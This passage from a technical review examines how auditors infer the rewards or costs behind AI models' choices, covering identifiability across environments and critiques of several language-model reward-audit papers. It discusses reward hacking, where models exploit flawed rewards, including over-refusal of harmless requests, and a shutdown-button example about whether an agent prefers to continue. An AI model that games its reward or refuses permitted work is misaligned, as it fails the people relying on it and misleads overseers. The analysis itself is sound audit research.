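Yamin and colleagues conclude that models describe their own objectives poorly. The gap between stated and inferred costs is large for three of the four configurations, but two features of the study exaggerate it. The researchers fitted the inferred costs to the same decisions they used for scoring, which gives those costs an advantage. They also asked the models what the costs should be, not what costs they apply, so some of the mismatch may be between what a model recommends and what it does. The costs Llama stated for particular patients did almost as well as the inferred ones.

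The last two columns come from prompts that included a probability, either the model's own earlier estimate or a reference figure calculated from the data. With these prompts, the models became more decisive, and the inferred penalty for deferral rose relative to the penalty for a false alarm. Repeating a model's own estimate in the prompt changed its apparent preferences, even though the estimate should have added nothing to what the model already believed.

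At least two other explanations could account for this shift. The model may not have used its stated probability when it made the original decisions. Or, because the prompt asked whether it could decide, the model may have answered "no" to report uncertainty rather than to defer. Seeing a number may then have made it more willing to say "yes". The choices alone aren't enough to tell whether one of these explanations is right or the model really changed how it weighs the downsides.

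Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the models' stated beliefs affected their results. Adding random noise that shifted probabilities by about 10% changed the median cost ratios by no more than 2.5% under the original prompt, and averaging five answers from each model changed them by less than 2%. These checks address only random errors. If a model consistently stated odds of illness twice as high as those it acted on, an auditor would infer half the true ratio of the cost of a missed illness to the cost of a false alarm, and averaging more answers wouldn't help.

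### Are beliefs and preferences separable?

If beliefs and costs are separate parts of a model's decisions, an auditor should be able to change one, keep the other fixed, and predict the result. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding either a set of costs or the reference probability to the prompt. For each change, they compared the predicted reduction in total cost with the actual reduction across models, conditions and sets of target costs.

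| What the prompt added | What the prediction changed | Correlation with the actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Target costs | Costs, to the target | 0.56 |
| Target costs | Costs, to those inferred after the prompt | 0.91 |
| Reference probability | Beliefs, to the reference probability | −0.26 |
| Reference probability | Beliefs, and costs to those inferred after the prompt | 0.75 |

The predictions behind the correlations of 0.91 and 0.75 use costs fitted to the decisions made after the change, so these correlations show that a set of costs can describe the decisions under each prompt fairly well. Only the correlations of 0.56 and −0.26 test whether an auditor could have predicted the effect in advance.

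The prediction was moderately useful for costs. It was imperfect partly because the models didn't fully adopt the costs in the prompt. The inferred ratios usually moved towards the target but often stopped short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

The prediction failed for probabilities. Supplying the reference probability tended to help slightly less where correcting a model's beliefs should have helped most. Yamin and colleagues infer that the new information also changed the models' effective preferences. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't reliably predict decisions by combining costs inferred under one prompt with beliefs supplied in another.

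An auditor can reduce the confound by stating the probabilities in every case. Doing so raised the match between decisions and inferred costs to at least 85% for every configuration. The resulting ratios describe how a model trades one error against another when it is given the probabilities. They may not apply when a doctor gives the model only a list of symptoms and it has to estimate the probabilities itself.

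## Do weights inferred in one environment hold in another?

Suppose the inspection office starts delivering the parcels it has checked, so that requesting an inspection now ends the courier robot's job. An auditor has a log from the old arrangement, in which the courier requested inspections on 69% of its jobs, and wants to predict what it will do under the new one. The auditor assumes that each reward belongs to an action, whatever that action leads to. The four rewards that fit the log with β = 1 then give these predictions:

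| Reward function | Deliver unchecked | Request inspection | Inspection rate, old environment | Inspection rate, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 69% | 27% |
| Potential of 3 on "inspected" | 1 | 2.7 | 69% | 85% |
| Potentials of −4 and −4.44 | 5 | 0 | 69% | under 1% |
| Myopic | −1.17 | −0.37 | 69% | 69% |

In the new environment, an unchecked delivery scores 1 and an inspection scores 0 under the original reward, while under the first shaped reward the inspection scores 2.7 and the unchecked delivery scores 1. The two rewards therefore predict opposite behaviour there, even though no amount of data from the old environment can distinguish them.

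The disagreement depends on i, the reward for delivering an inspected parcel. In the old environment, the value of the request was its own reward plus 0.9i, which was 0.8 more than the reward for an unchecked delivery. Once the request ends the job, the courier no longer gets the 0.9i, so the difference becomes 0.8 − 0.9i. The old log doesn't determine i, so it doesn't determine this difference either.

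This is consistent with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment with the same discount, because the theorem requires recalculating the shaping terms for each environment. The 2.7 was 0.9 times the potential of 3 on the "inspected" state. In the new environment the request leads to the end of the job, which has potential 0, so the recalculated bonus is 0 and the shaped reward agrees with the original. An auditor who has inferred a table of rewards for actions can't do this recalculation, because the table lists 2.7 without showing how much of it came from shaping.

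### Rewards that depend on the next state

If an auditor lets the reward for each step depend on the state it leads to, shaping does no harm in the new environment, but successor redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action, does. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any two sets of transition probabilities, some reward fits the old behaviour exactly as well as the true one and has any chosen average in the new environment for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. These averages can be chosen separately for each action in each state.

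For example, suppose the share of customers at home for unchecked deliveries rises from 80% to 95%. If we take the inspected route's 1.8 as given, the old log fixes the average reward of an unchecked delivery at 1. A reward of 133 for finding the customer at home and −527 for finding nobody gives this average, since 0.8 × 133 − 0.2 × 527 = 1. In the new environment, the same rewards average 0.95 × 133 − 0.05 × 527 = 100. An auditor could choose the two rewards to produce any other average in the new environment while keeping the old average at 1.

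Skalse and colleagues conclude that, if the dynamics differ in enough states, the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. But this result has limits in practice. It doesn't hold if rewards depend only on the state and action, and not on the next state, although the shaping problem from the first example then returns. It also requires extreme rewards when the dynamics change only a little. If no reward in the example can exceed 5 in size, the new average lies between 0.25 and about 2.1. With the inspected route still worth 1.8, this limits the predicted inspection rate to between 42% and 82%. Finally, the theorem proves only that such rewards exist, so an auditor with a good reason to think them unlikely can still make a prediction, as long as the audit states the reason.

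People who transfer rewards usually pick one reward by convention. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the average reward of each state under a chosen policy, and note that the transferred reward is defined only after this step. They then reduce the effect of estimation errors by solving for the old and new environments together. This helps when there is too little data, but it can't correct a wrong convention. For the courier, the predicted inspection rate in the new environment is 69% if the convention sets i to 0 and 27% if it sets i to 2.

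### Predictions that hold for every reward that fits

Economists often want to predict the effect of a policy that no one has tried, using payoffs that the data don't determine. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which of these predictions the data still determine. With A actions and X states there are AX payoffs, but the choice probabilities supply only (A − 1)X independent numbers, so X payoffs stay free. A prediction is determined if it is the same whatever values the free payoffs take.

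The table shows the courier under two rewards that fit the same log. In the second row, the courier could previously deliver an inspected parcel or abandon it. Abandoning it is worth 0.5 under the original reward and −2.5 under the shaped one.

| Change | Inspection rate, original reward | Inspection rate, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 to the reward for an unchecked delivery | 57% | 57% |
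| Forbid delivering inspected parcels, so that the courier can only abandon them | 37% | 37% |
| Double the reward for delivering an inspected parcel | 93% | 48% |
| End the job when the courier requests an inspection | 27% | 85% |

The log is enough to make the first two predictions. A fixed addition changes every candidate reward by the same known amount, so it changes the gap between the routes by a known amount. The effect of removing an option is predictable if the remaining options still lead where they did before, because the log shows how much better one way of finishing the job is than the other. The third change multiplies i, which the log doesn't determine. Doubling i helps the inspected route if i is 2 and hurts it if i is −1.

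Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only three kinds of change to payoffs are safe in every environment: adding fixed amounts, multiplying all payoffs by the same number, and adding the same amount to all payoffs. The last has no effect in their model because the model never ends. Any other change must be checked against the transition probabilities. A new option is safe only if its payoff and consequences are a known blend of those of existing options.

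It is never safe to predict how one group would behave if it had another group's payoff for a single action. Suppose two couriers behave identically, and we want to predict what the first would do if it valued inspection requests as the second does. If both have the original reward, the first still inspects 69% of parcels. If only the second has the shaped reward, the first gets 2.7 for a request, the inspected route is worth 4.5, and it inspects 97%. Swapping all the payoffs is safe when both groups face the same transition probabilities, but then the prediction is just that the first group will behave like the second.

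Setting an unknown weight to zero can lead to wrong predictions about a new environment. In one simulation, a firm pays 9 to enter a market and 5.5 in fixed costs for each period it stays, and it recovers 10 when it leaves. Researchers can't infer all three numbers from its choices, so they usually set one to zero. Setting the exit value to zero gives an estimated entry cost of −0.5, as if the firm earned money by entering. Setting the fixed cost to zero gives an entry cost of 113.5. Both models reproduce the firm's choices exactly. When demand is low, the firm enters 73% of the time, and a fixed subsidy of 0.9 raises this to 80% in the true model and in both estimated ones. A 10% cut in the entry cost is also worth 0.9 to the firm, but the first estimated model predicts that entry will fall slightly, and the second predicts that the firm will almost always enter.

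### Farmers and replanting costs

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same split in data on American farmland. Each year a field's owner either plants crops or doesn't, and the cost of planting depends on how long the field has been out of crops. They fitted two models. In the first, they assumed, as in earlier work, that leaving a field without crops has no switching costs. In the second, they estimated those costs from the resale prices of land.

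Both models gave a long-run elasticity of 0.57, meaning that a permanent 10% rise in crop returns would eventually increase cropland by roughly 5.7%. The figures match because the prediction uses only the response to returns, which the observed choices determine.

The second prediction was about the effect of a higher replanting cost, which a fertiliser tax might cause. The researchers raised the cost by a tenth of each model's estimate of the benefit of leaving a field fallow for a year, which lets the soil recover. In the first model, planting costs $722 an acre straight after a crop and $2,584 after a fallow year, so the estimated benefit is negative and the change lowers the replanting cost, as a subsidy would. In the second, the costs are $1,229 and $1,119, so the benefit is positive and the replanting cost rises as intended. The first model predicts that cropland would grow, by 32%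 according to the paper's text, and the second that it would shrink by half as much.

The researchers could not have decided between the two models from the choices alone. They rejected the assumption of zero switching costs because of the resale prices, so the second model has better support. However, that model assumes that the price of a field equals its value to the owner.

### Which audit predictions are safe?

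Auditors usually make counterfactual predictions without calling them that. For example, an AI purchasing agent might be able to buy a product directly or first ask a person for approval. An auditor with a long record of the agent's choices and a correct behavioural model can predict how often it would ask if one supplier disappeared, or if direct purchases carried an extra fee. To predict the effect of the fee, the auditor must convert it into reward, so the record must contain enough variation in price to determine the agent's weight on money.

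The auditor can't predict from the same record how often the agent would ask if approval took a week instead of a minute, or if asking handed the whole purchase over to someone else. Both changes alter what asking leads to, and the record doesn't show whether the agent asks because it values approval or because of what usually follows. The same problem arises when the simulated consequences in a test environment differ from the real ones. The auditor also can't predict what the agent would do if it cared about approval 10% more, or as much as another model does.

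If the list of features that affect payoffs is correct, the agent's observed choices determine more predictions about its behaviour in a new environment. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider payoffs with a fixed part for each action and a part that responds to observed conditions such as prices. The choices determine only the second part. That is enough to predict how the agent would behave if only that part changed, or if conditions it can't influence changed, such as prices becoming more volatile. Without this structure, the choices generally wouldn't determine even the effect of more volatile prices.

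When the environment changes, it is easier to predict how an agent will behave than how much better or worse off it will be. If the change is a fixed addition to payoffs, the agent's observed choices determine both. For other changes, those choices may determine the new behaviour but not the change in value.

### A second environment

Observing the agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, because the ambiguity differs between them. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds. Representational ambiguity, which they consider superficial, arises when different rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment. For example, doubling the reward doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally. Experimental ambiguity is between rewards that could be distinguished by observing the agent in some other environment. If the auditor can choose any environments, their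 algorithm finds the reward on d states to within ε after O(log(d/ε)) environments, so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the same idea to a series of tasks and aims to generalise to new ones, whereas most earlier methods only copied behaviour in the old tasks.

One extra environment is enough to settle the dispute about the courier. Suppose it also works in a second district, where the inspection office loses half the parcels and a loss ends the job. The courier knows this, and its reward for the request is the same whether or not the parcel goes missing. Write r for the reward for requesting an inspection and u for an unchecked delivery. The two inspection rates, 69% and 47.5%, give two equations:

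- first district: r + 0.9i − u = 0.8
- second district: r + 0.45i − u = −0.1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.45i = 0.9, so i = 2. The auditor can now confirm that the courier places a positive weight on delivering inspected parcels, a claim that failed the test when there was only one log. The equations also give r − u = −1, so if a request ended the job, the courier would inspect 27% of parcels. The log from the second district rules out the shaped reward, which has i = −1 and predicted an inspection rate of 78% there.

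If the discount is an unknown γ, the same two rates give γi = 1.8, and r − u is still −1. So i is positive whatever γ is, and only its size depends on the discount. Choices in one environment don't determine the discount either. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) report in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that most economic studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99. They instead assumed only that the payoff from a crop rises with its profitability. For a group of Iowa fields whose owners planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, this put the discount between 0.681 and 0.848, below the usual range.

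*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives a general condition for identifying the reward of an agent that earns a bonus for randomness. The agent's behaviour in two environments, or under two discount factors in one environment, determines the reward up to an added constant if no other change to the reward would be potential shaping in both cases. This is typically true when the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next.

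Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a calculation. For one agent with policy π, the rewards that fit are the myopic reward plus potential shaping, with a free number v(s) for each state:

r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

A second agent with the same reward gives a second formula with its own v, and the two formulas must agree for every action in every state. With |S| states, these conditions form a system of linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, which leaves only that constant free. The matrix depends only on the transition probabilities and the discounts, so an auditor can check whether a pair of environments meets this condition before observing the agent in either.

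Rolland and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated pairs of environments, with 18 states and 5 actions in each environment, and every pair met the condition. Realistic environments may not meet it. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was 552 but needed to be 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three features (sales, existing capital and new investment) made it possible to determine all three weights.

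An auditor who only wants to predict behaviour in a particular new environment often doesn't need to determine the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing the agent in two environments is enough if observing it in the new one would reveal nothing further about the reward. In a grid world with wind, observing four agents, each facing a different wind pattern, was enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern, although the reward remained undetermined. The investment model also met the condition for predicting behaviour under much larger economic shocks than those in the data.

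### How different do the environments have to be?

Even when the rank condition holds, limited data may give only an imprecise estimate of i. Suppose the second district loses only 1% of inspected parcels instead of half. The condition still holds, and with exact inspection rates the auditor would still find that i = 2. But the two gaps are now 0.8 and 0.782, and the auditor has to divide their difference by 0.009, which magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 jobs from each district, a 95% confidence interval for i runs from about −19 to 23, compared with 1.6 to 2.4 when the second district loses half the parcels. To get an equally narrow interval with the 1% district, the auditor would need about 2.7 million jobs from each district.

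*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more alarming example, with two states and two actions. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in the second state. In one environment the actions have no effect on where the agent goes, and in another they have almost none. The rank condition holds, yet the opposite of the true reward fits the agent's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, where the actions matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward loses about 4.81 of the true return, when staying in the second state forever is worth 10.

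They propose measuring the difference between two environments by an angle. Each environment leaves some directions of the reward undetermined, and the angle shows how far apart these directions are (ignoring the constant, which both leave open). If the inferred reward makes the agent's behaviour in both environments optimal to within a small error e, then the loss in any new environment is at most

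e / (c × sin²(angle/2))

where c depends on the agent and the environments. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. An angle of zero means that the rank condition fails.

The bound is probably far too pessimistic to use directly. For the usual kind of randomness bonus, 1/c can grow exponentially as the agent becomes more far-sighted or less random, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Their simulations still support the general pattern. Two agents moved through a grid, each with wind from a different direction. When the wind was stronger, the two environments differed more, and the inferred rewards transferred better to a grid with a third wind direction and to one with rearranged controls.

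They also show that data from one environment can support predictions about a very similar one if the rewards are bounded. If i is between −5 and 5, an auditor can infer from the first district's log that the courier will inspect between 68% and 70% of parcels in the district that loses 1% of them. The auditor can therefore predict behaviour in a nearly identical environment without knowing much about the reward, but observing that behaviour adds little information about the reward.

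### Choosing the environments

If demonstrations are hard to obtain, the auditor should pick the environments that reveal the most about the agent's reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing them. The auditor first observes the agent in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment where the agent's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

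In one experiment, the agent had to reach one of three goals in a maze, and the method could choose among 100 mazes. A version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. The agent wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it valued all the ordinary squares equally.

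In another experiment, each method saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments with 20 states each. Villin and colleagues then measured the largest loss across 1,000 environments that the methods hadn't seen:

| Method | Loss × 100, training environments all about equally different | Loss × 100, some similar and some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
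| Active choice, with first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, inferred reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copied behaviour | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes simply from using several environments. Choosing among them matters more in the second column, where using each in turn wastes demonstrations on environments that are nearly the same. In the last two rows, inferring a reward in a single environment and optimising it elsewhere did worse than copying the agent's old behaviour, which is a concern for anyone who relies on only one.

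The theory guarantees good results only with the first phase, although the method did better without it. Villin and colleagues also prove that some error always remains if the new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. To remove this error, an auditor would have to find another environment that does reveal it. All the tests used small simulated environments and agents with linear rewards and a known β. Nobody has shown that the method works for an agent as complex as a language model.

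### Ambiguity that remains

Some claims stay untestable however many environments the auditor uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards that depend on something neither the agent's actions nor the rest of the environment affects, such as the weather. Suppose the courier gets an extra reward of 5 on every dry day, whatever it does. It can't make the day dry, so the bonus never changes its choices, and the auditor can't test the claim that the courier prefers dry weather, even with logs from a hundred cities. The auditor can still test whether the courier inspects more parcels when it rains.

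Behaviour also leaves an added constant undetermined, and that constant can matter in a new environment. Suppose an agent works on a task that never ends and receives a reward of 1 or 2 at each step, depending on its action. Subtracting 3 from every reward gives −2 or −1 and changes none of its choices, in this task or any other that never ends. Suppose the agent then gets a button that stops the task, with a reward of 0 from then on. With the original rewards it never gains by pressing the button, but with the reduced rewards it does best to press it at once. An auditor therefore can't tell from logs of endless tasks whether an agent would rather continue or stop. To find out, the auditor needs to include an environment in which the agent can stop.

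All these results assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment and turns it into choices by a known rule. Observing the agent in more environments won't necessarily identify an unknown rule, but it can expose a wrong assumption. Under these assumptions, the courier's inspection rates in the first two districts imply that it should request inspections on 59% of jobs in a third district, where the office loses a quarter of inspected parcels. If it requests them on 80%, either its reward differs between districts or it doesn't choose in the way the auditor assumed, and the three inspection rates alone don't show which.

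## What have reward-inference audits of language models established?

Checking whether an inferred reward is right requires knowing the true reward. Yamin and colleagues inferred costs from models' diagnoses but had no true costs to compare them with. Researchers on four other projects avoided this problem by training language models on rewards they had chosen, then trying to infer those rewards from text.

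*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar et al., 2024) trained two small models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou et al., 2025) did the same with four small models, and gave extra weight to comparisons that the inferred reward got wrong or barely got right. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, and added a second task, helpfulness. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) trained a larger model on five existing reward models in turn.

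| Audit | Models trained | Known reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70M and 410M parameters | Toxicity classifier | Labels 84% and 89% of sentences correctly |
| Patel and colleagues | Four models, 135M to 410M | Toxicity classifier | Best version scores a preferred text above a rejected one 92% of the time |
| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, 70M to 8B | Toxicity classifier; helpfulness reward model | Llama models: picks out the trained model's response in 75–77% of toxicity pairs and 73% of helpfulness pairs |
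| Beigi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Five reward models | Rank correlation of 0.81–0.89 with the known reward |

These are good results for prediction. How much they tell an auditor about the reward depends on what the data could have revealed.

### What pairs of responses can reveal

Auditors usually give the same prompt to the model before training (the baseline) and after training (the tuned model), then treat the tuned model's response as the winner without anyone comparing the two. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such pairs learns to predict which response came from the tuned model.

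Probability theory gives the best possible guess. Write π for the tuned model and π_ref for the baseline. If either response is equally likely to be the tuned one, the odds that it is y₁ and not y₂ are

π(y₁ | x) π_ref(y₂ | x) / [π(y₂ | x) π_ref(y₁ | x)]

Now suppose training reached the exact optimum of the reward minus λ times the divergence from the baseline, so that π is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/λ). The baseline probabilities cancel, and so does the constant for each prompt, which leaves

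log-odds = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / λ

The pairs therefore determine the training reward up to its scale and a term that depends only on the prompt. This is the same information as the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation (DPO), but an auditor can get it from sampled text without access to either model's probabilities.

An auditor might see one of the courier robot's jobs from before training and one from after, and know that exactly one of them was an inspection. The odds that the inspection was the later job are (0.198 × 0.9) / (0.802 × 0.1) ≈ 2.2, and the log of these odds is again the gap of 0.8.

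Beigi and colleagues prove a version of this result for one tuned response hidden among several baseline responses (they used four). They also prove that the term that depends only on the prompt remains undetermined. They say that differences in reward are uniquely determined, but this is only because their proof leaves out λ. An auditor can't calculate the size of any difference without knowing λ.

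Bou and colleagues fix the scale in a similar way. Their reward is θ·φ, where φ is the language model's internal representation averaged over the response, and the log-odds are αθ·Δ with α set in advance. The fitted θ then absorbs both α and λ. They remove the prompt-only term by assuming that the reward depends on the response alone. This assumption is reasonable for toxicity but strange for helpfulness, because it gives a response the same reward whether or not it answers the question.

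The pairs also show only what training changed. If the baseline already refused to reveal home addresses and training left this alone, the inferred weight on privacy will be about zero, however reliably the tuned model refuses. The method can estimate the direction in which one round of training pushed a model. Training pushed the courier towards inspections, for example, though it still delivers 80% of its parcels unchecked. This is narrower than the purpose Bou and colleagues give the method in their ICLR 2026 version, which is to verify "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve".

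Even the link to the training reward holds only if training reached the optimum. If the courier's developers had stopped training when it inspected 15% of parcels, the same calculation would give a gap of 0.46 instead of 0.8. With more than two possible responses, incomplete training could also change their inferred ranking.

The derivation doesn't cover the main experiment by Joselowitz and colleagues. They appear to have drawn their pairs from 750 toxic and 750 harmless online comments, chosen by label, to stand in for text from before and after training. A reward fitted to such pairs will distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones, whatever reward the developers used. A smaller demonstration used the models' own outputs, but it paired toxic ones from before training with harmless ones from after, so the choice of pairs again determined the result.

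### Accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity

Whether 73% accuracy on helpfulness is good depends on how often the two models respond differently. The courier robot did the same thing on both jobs in 74% of pairs, so even an auditor who knew its training reward exactly would have to guess at random on those pairs, and could pick out the later job only 55% of the time overall. Researchers who have both models can calculate this maximum accuracy from the models' probabilities. An accuracy of 73% would be excellent if the maximum were 75% and poor if it were 95%.

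The calibration figures that Bou and colleagues use to argue that the inferred probabilities are reliable are also inconsistent with the reported accuracies. Under the usual definitions, the two can't describe the same predictions. For the 1B Llama model on toxicity pairs, they report an average squared error of 0.053 and 75% accuracy. A wrong guess gives the correct answer a probability below one half, so its squared error is above 0.25. With a quarter of the guesses wrong, the average must be above 0.06. The helpfulness figures have the same problem.

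Joselowitz and colleagues found that their inferred rewards labelled sentences slightly more accurately than the true reward did. They count this as a success, which it would be for a toxicity filter, but in an audit it is a warning, because a faithful copy of the training reward would repeat its mistakes. Unless the difference comes only from where they placed the cut-off, the inferred reward differs from the one the developers used.

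Patel and colleagues measured fidelity separately, using a distance called STARC that is meant to ignore differences in scale and zero point. A lower distance means higher fidelity. They compared two standard methods with versions that emphasise failures, meaning pairs that the inferred reward misranks or nearly ties. One version used true toxicity labels to help identify the failures, and the other identified them on its own.

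| Method | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, max-margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard, max-entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures from true labels, max-margin | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failures from true labels, max-entropy | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found unaided, max-margin | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failures found unaided, max-entropy | 0.922 | 0.822 |

AUC is the probability that the inferred reward scores a random text of the preferred kind above a random text of the other kind. The version with the best AUC has one of the two worst distances from the true reward. The paper's text instead states that the unaided version came closest, but the table contradicts this. Only the versions that used true labels came closer than the standard methods, and an auditor of an unknown objective wouldn't have those labels.

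The distances need careful interpretation because the paper defines STARC in two ways. The main text describes rescaling both rewards before comparing them, but the appendix formula is an average squared error that quadruples when the inferred reward doubles. If the researchers used the appendix formula, the unaided versions may look worse only because their rewards are larger.

Correlation with the true reward can fail as a test for a similar reason, although it seems more direct. In the earlier example of tax and cooking answers, subtracting 5 from both tax scores changed no prediction, yet the rank correlation between the four original scores and the new ones is zero. If Beigi and colleagues pooled responses to different prompts, their correlations of 0.81–0.89 depend partly on a term that their proof does not determine. The high values would then be evidence that their network happened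 to set this term much as the true reward does, perhaps because both are language models trained on similar text. Correlations calculated within each prompt would avoid this problem, as does their pairwise accuracy of 84–88%, provided that each pair shares a prompt.

They also varied the number of pairs. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and stayed at 0.89 with 100,000. The early improvement seems to come from lower estimation error. The remaining gap could come from the free term, incomplete training or the limits of the network. More pairs of the same kind seem unlikely to close it.

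### Sizes, zero points and blame

Joselowitz and colleagues noticed that their method infers many different rewards for the same language model. Over 60 passes through the data, it produced 60 reward models for the 70M model, eight of which classified about equally well. Some gave high positive scores to harmless sentences, while others gave strongly negative scores to toxic ones. The researchers see this variety as a strength because it reflects different human preferences, and they suggest that developers choose the reward that suits their task.

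Part of the variety among the eight models does not reflect real disagreement. Subtracting 10 from every score turns a reward that "rewards harmless text" into one that "penalises toxic text" without changing the comparisons between texts or the best policy under the usual training objective. The models may also rank some sentences differently, which would be a real disagreement. An auditor could find it by matching the models' means and spreads before comparing them.

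The free zero point also affects the accuracy figures, because comparisons alone can't show where to put the cut-off between harmless and toxic sentences. The 70M model's reward averaged 11.1 for harmless sentences and 1.1 for toxic ones, with standard deviations of 5.8 and 4.9. If the scores are roughly normal, a cut-off at 6 labels about 83% of sentences correctly, and a cut-off at 0 only about 69%. According to an appendix, the model correctly labelled 99% of harmless test sentences but only half of the toxic ones, as would be expected if the cut-off were too low.

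The average reward scores for toxic and harmless text were 26 apart for the 410M model and 10 apart for the smaller model. The researchers interpret the wider gap as better performance, but they had also set the method a target minimum margin of 10 for the larger model and 5 for the smaller. Dividing each gap by the spread of the scores removes the effect of scale and gives separations of 2.7 and 1.9. The larger model's reward therefore still separates the two kinds of text more cleanly, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

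Beigi and colleagues also try to identify which features of the reward cause reward hacking, where a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. Using the autoencoder features described earlier, they take 100 to 500 known examples of hacking and flag any feature whose positive contribution to the score is at least two standard deviations above its usual level. Rescaling the reward doesn't affect this test, but the prompt-only term does. Suppose the known examples are refusals of harmless questions that mention weapons. A feature that responds to the word "weapon" in the prompt might add 3 to the score of every response. This wouldn't change which response scores higher, but the test could still flag the feature as a cause of refusals. Comparing contributions between two responses to the same prompt would remove such features.

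The researchers got better evidence by penalising the flagged features in further training. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. These are changes in behaviour, so they don't depend on any convention for the reward. The method needs examples of reward hacking in advance, so it is unlikely to find a kind that nobody has noticed.

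### Does a smaller set of rewards mean less ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues' most distinctive claim is that their method reduces ambiguity and can measure the reduction. They start with a prior in which every weight is independent with mean zero, and update it with the pairs to get a posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data. They split the pairs into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For the 1B Llama model, it fell in every round.

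A narrower posterior need not mean less ambiguity. Suppose two features are identical in every response, so that the data can determine only the sum of their weights. Give each weight a prior variance of 1, and let the pairs supply 100 units of information about the sum (as much as 100 measurements with a variance of 1). The inverse of the exact posterior covariance is

[ 101  100 ]
[ 100  101 ]

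The data reduce the variance of θ₁ + θ₂ from 2 to 2/201, or about 0.01, while the variance of θ₁ − θ₂ stays at 2. An auditor therefore learns nothing from the data about how the combined weight is split between the two features.

To make the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with a distribution in which all the weights are independent. In the example, such an approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/101, or about 0.01, which is the variance it would have if we already knew the other weight. The implied variance of the difference between the weights is then about 0.02, a hundred times too small.

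| | Prior | Exact posterior | Independent fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the sum | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Variance of the difference | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Log-determinant | 0 | −5.3 | −9.2 |

The log-determinant falls even for the exact posterior, because it sums the information gained across all directions and so doesn't show that one direction gained none. More generally, if two rewards predict the same data, exact Bayesian updating never changes their relative probability, so any difference between their posterior probabilities comes from the prior.

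Many coordinates of a language model's representation are correlated. The researchers standardised the coordinates but did not remove the correlations, so their fit, which treats the weights as independent, probably understates the uncertainty about individual weights. The size of this error depends on the correlations.

The measure probably wouldn't detect a wrong reward. In a logistic model, a pair is most informative about the weights when its predicted probability is closest to 50%. If someone shuffled the labels at random, the fitted weights would stay near zero, every prediction would stay near 50%, and the posterior would probably narrow at least as fast as with the real labels. Running the audit on shuffled labels would be an easy way to check this.

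An appendix compares the five-round procedure with a single round on the 1B Llama model. The log-determinant was −196 after the single round and −897 after five, which the researchers describe as a dramatic gain in identifiability. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior however the data are divided, because it multiplies the same likelihoods. In the two-feature example, the independent fit gives each weight a variance of 1/101 after either five rounds of 20 units or one round of 100.

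The most likely explanation is that the single round used less data. The appendix doesn't give the amount, but the main text uses "single-round inference" for the result after round 1, when the method had seen a fifth of the pairs. The numbers fit this explanation. The 1B Llama model has 2,048 weights. If each had a prior variance of 1 and the data constrained them all equally, five times the information that produced −196 would give about −830, not far from −897. If both fits used all the data, the difference would have to come from the approximation. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that updating in rounds removes ambiguity.

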